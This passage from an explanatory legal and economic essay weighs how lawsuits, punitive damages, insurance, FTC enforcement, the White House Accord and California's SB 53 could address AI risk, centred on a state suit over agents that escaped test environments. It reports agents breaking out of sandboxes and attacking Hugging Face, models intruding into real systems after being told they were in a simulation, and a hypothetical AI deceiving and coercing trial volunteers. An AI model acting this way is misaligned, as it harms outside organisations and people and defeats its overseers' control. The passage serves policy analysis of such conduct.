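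Although the state could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, a lawsuit gives it broader powers to question OpenAI's staff under oath and demand documents under a judge's supervision. But OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the claims, and it can object that some records would teach attackers how to exploit its systems. That objection deserves more weight than trade secrecy does in an ordinary consumer case, and a judge could address it by limiting who sees the records.

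Disclosure has already done OpenAI some harm, since much of the news coverage of the suit mentions the figure of 80. Like the accuracy cases, this gives companies a reason not to measure, though a developer that had not counted escapes would struggle to show that anybody was monitoring its agents.

### What an order to abate the danger could require

In California a public nuisance is something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, property or comfort of a whole community or a considerable number of people. It doesn't have to affect them all equally. A court can order the defendant to abate it, which means to remove the danger.

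OpenAI may argue that its agents harmed certain organisations and not the public, just as a burglary is not a public nuisance even though it makes the neighbours nervous. The state answers that nearly everyone depends on computers that such agents could attack, and that the agents did reach code used by a great many other programs. The strength of that answer will depend on the incidents. One attack on Hugging Face looks like a private wrong, whereas dozens of escapes that OpenAI doesn't know how to prevent look more like a continuing danger to anyone with an internet connection.

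The court also has to be satisfied that the danger still exists. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and published technical and independent reports. California cites a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that is right, the improvements made for the July models may not be enough for the next ones.

Abatement orders can go a long way. In 1997 the Supreme Court of California upheld an order that stopped members of a street gang from appearing together in one San Jose neighbourhood, although standing on a street with a friend is perfectly legal. In OpenAI's case, a judge could require it to:

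- have an outside expert try to break its test environments before it runs agents with the safeguards off
- keep monitoring on separate systems that the agents can't reach, with staff on duty who can stop an experiment
- tell the attorney general and the affected organisation about every escape within a few days
- suspend the riskiest tests after an escape until an expert has found the cause

OpenAI would struggle to claim that it cannot suspend work at all, because it has already done so. Headwaters Wire reported that the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. However, that pause lasted only six days, and a voluntary pause is easier to accept than one with no fixed end.

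A judge could supervise orders like these more easily than Florida's proposed ban on human-like language, because an agent either reached an outside system or didn't. Deciding whether to order a result or precautions would be harder. An order that "no agent may access an outside computer without permission" is clear, but OpenAI might be unable to guarantee compliance without stopping the tests altogether. OpenAI could comply with a list of precautions, but the list could be out of date within months, so the order would need a way to revise it.

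Abatement can also require a defendant to pay money. A California court found that lead paint in older homes was a public nuisance and ordered three companies to pay into a fund for inspecting the homes and removing the paint. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. OpenAI could similarly have to pay for a search of the systems its agents entered, in case the agents left something behind. Such a fund pays to remove a danger, not to compensate people for past losses, so Hugging Face would need to bring its own suit to recover what it spent on stopping the attack.

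### The other developers

OpenAI's main public response, as Boone reported, is that California seems to be singling out one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. This objection has some merit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests after being told they were in a simulation. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests.

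Pointing to other companies' incidents is a weak legal defence, because a state may sue one company without suing the others. Those incidents could still be evidence for either side. They support OpenAI if they show that careful developers can't yet prevent escapes, and California if they show that everybody in the industry knew the risk or that the other companies noticed sooner and lost control less often. Nobody can compare the companies fairly until they count incidents in the same way and publish the results.

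California's suit, like Florida's, can bind only OpenAI. The FTC is investigating several developers at once, and four nonprofits have tried to reach the whole industry through the courts. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same statute Bonta used. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to Georgia's paywalled vote count data, both of which news reports attribute to Anthropic's models.

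Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the state, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The Supreme Court of California held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverts staff time to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may meet it. Only public authorities may seek civil penalties under the statute, and the nonprofits are asking for an injunction. A judge who granted one against all five developers would have to write terms that fit five sets of incidents, some much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

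## Why catastrophic risk is hard to reach with these laws

In every case so far, the defendant could in principle pay for the harm, or the authority could order it to stop before the harm grew. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm so large that no company could pay for it. For example, a user might build a biological weapon with a model's help, or a developer might permanently lose control of its agents.

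The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compared two ways of making dangerous activities safer. Liability makes a company pay after it has hurt someone, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. Regulation tells the company beforehand what precautions to take. Shavell identified four things that decide which works better:

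1. whether companies or the authority know more about the risk
2. whether a company could pay in full for the harm
3. whether it might escape being sued
4. what each system costs to run

He concluded that societies are broadly right to leave everyday accidents mostly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Anna's wrong methotrexate dose resembles an everyday accident, but an engineered pandemic clearly does not.

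### Who knows the risk

Developers know their own models far better than any authority does, which favours liability over regulation. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator can't tell companies apart and sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, a company that expects to pay for harm adjusts its precautions to its own risk.

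This advantage shrinks when companies misjudge the risk. Shavell extended his model to a case where the regulator knows something companies don't about the size of the harm. If companies underestimate the harm, they take too little care, and the regulator can correct this with a higher standard. Biological weapons may be such a case, because governments hold secret information about who is trying to build them and what those people lack.

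A developer that loses control of a model may not know what has already happened. According to California, OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Shavell (2008) wrote in *Liability for Accidents* that liability has an advantage where victims naturally observe how harm comes about. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but if agents hid better, there might be nobody in a position to sue.

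### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company is worth $850 billion, and its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm over the next ten years. The expected harm is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most a thousandth of $850 billion, or $0.85 billion. Other people bear the remaining $9.15 billion of expected harm.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's model, society wants to minimise

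*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

where *x* is what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm. The company instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that someone sues it successfully and *y* is what it owns. Even if *q* is 1, the company in the example counts only 8.5 percent of the harm.

Now suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and halves the risk. It prevents $5 billion in expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But it saves the company only $425 million in expected liability, so a company that cared only about liability would not buy it.

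The companies concerned may be worth more than $850 billion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Higher valuations help, but not enough:

| Company's value | Maximum expected liability | Share of the harm | Harm a safety dollar must prevent to pay for itself |
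|---|---|---|---|
| $850 billion | $0.85 billion | 8.5% | $11.76 |
| $1.4 trillion | $1.4 billion | 14% | $7.14 |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | 20% | $5.00 |

These figures are also optimistic, because much of an AI company's value comes from profits that investors expect later. A catastrophe might eliminate those profits, leaving victims to recover only what the company's chips and buildings are worth.

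In an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gave the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system might kill even more. The people who run AI companies have other reasons to avoid such a disaster, including the risk of dying in it themselves. Shavell's model describes only the incentive that the threat of liability adds to those reasons.

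### Escaping suit, and the cost of enforcement

A company might also avoid paying because nobody can prove its part in the harm. If someone releases a pathogen after consulting three chatbots and several textbooks, investigators may never work out which chatbot helped, or whether any of them made a difference. If the person used a downloaded model, there may be no record of the conversation. The law on harm to people who never used the product is also unsettled, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits illustrate.

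When companies sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause, economists' standard answer is to raise the damages. If a company has a one in four chance of having to pay for $100 million in harm, a court can award $400 million when the company is caught, which brings the expected payment back to $100 million. But this works only if the company can pay the larger sum, and a company that can't pay $10 trillion can't pay four times that amount.

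Shavell's fourth factor, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect companies that may never hurt anyone. But court cases are expensive, and Shavell cited estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. For catastrophic risk, a regulator looks cheap compared with the expected harm. A regulator with 1,000 employees at $300,000 each a year would cost $3 billion over ten years, against $10 billion of expected harm from one company in the example.

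In Shavell's model, combining liability with regulation works best when companies can usually pay and victims usually sue, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies beyond the minimum standard. If companies own too little or are too unlikely to face a suit, liability adds nothing to regulation. Both situations can arise with the same chatbot. The threat of a suit from Anna gives its developer a reason to check drug doses, but does little to prevent a pandemic.

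### Weil's proposal to collect the money earlier

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability can do much more. The paper replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI. To address the judgment-proof problem, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, in smaller cases that could have been far worse.

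One example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. The company can afford to compensate them. But it built a system that would hurt people to finish a task, and it was partly luck that the task was so limited.

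In the earlier example, ordinary liability leaves a gap of $9.15 billion. If the company can expect 50 smaller such cases over the same ten years, courts can close the gap by adding $183 million to the damages in each. If the $1 billion safety measure halves the number of smaller cases as well as the catastrophic risk, the company avoids 25 of these additions, which saves it $4.575 billion on top of the $425 million. The total saving of $5 billion equals the expected harm that the measure prevents and exceeds its cost, so the company buys it.

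This depends on the measure reducing both risks. Suppose the company can halve the smaller cases for $100 million by adding a filter that catches clumsy deception but would miss cleverer deception. The company still saves $4.575 billion, but the catastrophic risk is as high as before. It may even be higher, because the company and the public now see fewer warnings. Weil conceded this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the damages formula to weigh heavily how closely each type of harm tracks the catastrophic risk. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face would then lead to much larger punitive damages than Anna's wrong dose.

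That seems right in theory, but a court would need to know how much a precaution against one harm reduces the risk of another that has never happened. No one knows whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, either. If it is 1 in 10,000, the right addition is $18.3 million per case, and if it is 1 in 100, it is $1.83 billion. A jury would have to choose between reasonable experts whose estimates differ by at least that factor of 100.

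### Legal limits on punitive damages

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that his proposal needs changes to US law. The two main shortcomings he identifies are that current law usually requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

He would deal with the first by making developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. Shavell's work supports this. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has no financial reason to do less of the dangerous activity. A court can judge whether a developer tested a model properly, but it would struggle to find the developer negligent for training so many powerful models.

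The second limit is partly constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the victims of the clinical trial suffered $5 million in harm, an extra $183 million would be almost 37 times that. If courts capped punitive awards at nine times the compensation, 50 such cases would bring in $2.25 billion, about a quarter of the gap.

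Supporters of Weil's proposal can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Almost all of Weil's extra $183 million reflects risk to people outside the case. A court that wanted to adopt his proposal would have to distinguish these rulings, and a legislature couldn't overrule them, because they interpret the Constitution.

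Punitive damages also normally require something worse than carelessness. In California, a plaintiff has to show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. That may be hard to show for the clinical trial, because although the system deceived people, perhaps nobody at the company did.

Courts are also slow. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and their case still doesn't seem to have a trial date. A developer that replaces its models every few months might run a dangerous model and several successors before a jury awarded damages, although a company that takes the threat of a lawsuit seriously will act before the verdict.

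A legislature could avoid many of these difficulties by charging companies for risk directly. Shavell pointed out that a company can pay a tax based on expected harm without owning enough to pay for the actual harm. The company in the example could afford $10 billion over ten years. The government would still need an estimate of the risk, but one agency could make it once and revise it, instead of 50 juries each making their own.

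### Compulsory insurance

Governments often require insurance for dangerous activities, such as driving. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve decisions about whether to engage in a harmful activity. They can also shut out companies with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. Insurance gives companies a reason to be more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are and charge careless ones more. Otherwise, it weakens their incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the harm.

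At Harvard in February 2026, Weil proposed insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). A developer whose model could help with a biological weapon would need much more coverage than the maker of a grammar checker.

The rules for nuclear power suggest how far an insurance requirement might go. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large US reactor carries about $500 million in private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Requiring $16 billion in cover would make a huge difference for a start-up worth $1 billion, but almost none for the company worth $850 billion, which could have paid that much anyway. Insurers would have to cover that company's losses above $850 billion, and all the world's reinsurers together hold less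 than $1 trillion in capital.

The better argument for insuring large developers is that an insurer has its own money at risk, so it would have a reason to find out whether a sandbox actually contains the model, and it can refuse cover until it has seen the test results. But it would mostly care about losses up to the policy limit, so it faces a smaller version of the judgment-proof problem itself. It also has no record of past catastrophes to base its prices on, and a premium based on guesswork does little to reward a company for being careful.

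### Enforcing what companies have promised

All of these proposals depend on an injury or an estimate of one, but a false statement can be unlawful without either. AI companies have published many statements about catastrophic risk, including safety frameworks like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A memo from the Institute for Law & AI lists the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing authorities over the most advanced AI models.

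The FTC developed this approach with privacy policies. In the late 1990s most US companies had no legal duty to publish one, but if a company did, the FTC treated breaking it as deception. The case closest to AI safety is probably the one it brought against Microsoft in 2002. Microsoft had claimed that strong security protected the passwords and card details stored in its Passport service. The FTC alleged that Microsoft's precautions fell short of this claim, although it had not found any break-ins. The settlement required Microsoft to get an outside assessment of its security every two years for 20 years.

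The FTC could do much the same with a safety framework. Suppose a developer says it tests whether each model can help people make biological weapons before releasing it, and an employee reveals that it skipped the tests for its latest model. The FTC could act on that without waiting for a weapon or estimating how likely one was. Because penalties under Section 5 are limited, the first case would probably bring only an order, but violating an order can be expensive. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for allegedly violating it.

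### The White House Accord

The newest promises come from an agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways
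- an internal team that checks those controls
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Because it says that companies *should* establish these layers, its text alone would be hard to prove false. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed to in December. The last column of the table shows how little each promise would require.

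| Promise | Deadline | Minimum that would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | A small team with no power to delay a release |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | A signed contract, since no date applies to finishing the audit |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | A published timetable, however slow |
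| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | Standards that the company wrote for itself |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | January 31, 2027 | An honest attempt to arrange one |

A company that missed a deadline would not necessarily have deceived anyone. A promise about the future is misleading if the company never meant to keep it, which is hard to prove. The White House, not the companies, also published this list. If a company announced in January that it had already hired an independent auditor, however, it would be making its own statement of fact, which an authority could check by asking for the contract.

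The FTC is also in an awkward position. Andrew Ferguson voted as its chairman to withdraw the Rytr order, and he is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates. He will know exactly what the companies promised, but the administration has presented the Accord as a success, and suing a signatory would suggest otherwise. This gives the FTC a reason to hold back that state attorneys general don't have.

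Promises that companies make privately to the government are even harder to enforce under consumer protection law. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework, under which the government reviews advanced models. A company that broke a confidential promise might have misled officials, but it couldn't have misled consumers with a promise they had no way to see.

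### California's SB 53

California designed SB 53 to address catastrophic risk. The law, which did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

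The statute removes much of the difficulty of using general consumer law. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). A large developer can also face a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The attorney general can therefore bring a case over a skipped test even if the company never claimed to have done it and no consumer had read the framework.

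The weak point is the penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which the legislature cut from $10 million, according to the California Assembly. A developer that saved $20 million by skipping tests would be $19 million ahead after paying the maximum for one violation. California could count several violations or seek an injunction under its unfair competition statute, so the threat is somewhat larger. But only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and individuals can't sue over a breach, as National Law Review noted.

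It may also be hard to find out whether a developer skipped anything. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The state receives developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, the public can't obtain these under the state's records law. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised totals of reported incidents, ZwillGen wrote. Much will depend on employees, whom the statute protects when they report certain dangers or violations.

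The Accord could help if companies wrote their promise of an external auditor into their SB 53 frameworks. California could then penalise them for breaking a promise that the president called only a moral obligation. This would work only while SB 53 is in force, and the federal government has been looking for ways to preempt state AI laws.

### Vague promises and promises nobody reads

Many safety commitments are as vague and hard to disprove as a slogan like "your everyday assistant". Even a precise commitment may apply only once the company decides that its model has reached a certain level of danger. If the company decides it has not, an authority would have to show that this rating was unreasonable, which would require expert evidence and perhaps access to the model.

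SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a developer whose sandbox fails despite serious work. It also gives a company a defence whenever experts disagree, which they often do about risks that nobody has seen. But the exemption covers only statements, and the law lists the penalty for failing to follow a framework separately.

The privacy cases are a weaker precedent on whether consumers care. Someone who gave Microsoft her card number had an obvious personal reason to want it kept safe. Anna bears almost the same risk from an engineered pandemic whether or not she uses a chatbot, so a promise about biological testing may not affect which one she picks. A company could use this argument to rebut the FTC's presumption that express claims matter to consumers. A hospital or bank that reads a developer's framework before signing a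 contract would provide better evidence than Anna that the promise matters to customers.

### Companies that promise less

Strict enforcement would also give companies a reason to weaken their safety frameworks, just as the accuracy cases discourage them from making measurable claims. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may have been a sensible response to competition, but it also means that fewer actions would violate the framework.

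Privacy law offers only limited help. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out information it had already collected. The FTC treated the change itself as unfair because customers had handed over their information under the old promise. But a safety framework mostly concerns models that don't exist yet, and a company can usually announce new rules for those.

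SB 53 prevents a large developer from withdrawing its framework altogether and requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and responds to incidents, but the developer decides how much danger is acceptable.

A company can also comply with deception law by being frank about a risk. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If that warning is accurate, nobody has been deceived, but the risk is just as large. To reduce it, a legislature would have to set the precautions itself, as Shavell recommended for hazards that could cause more harm than companies could pay for. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.
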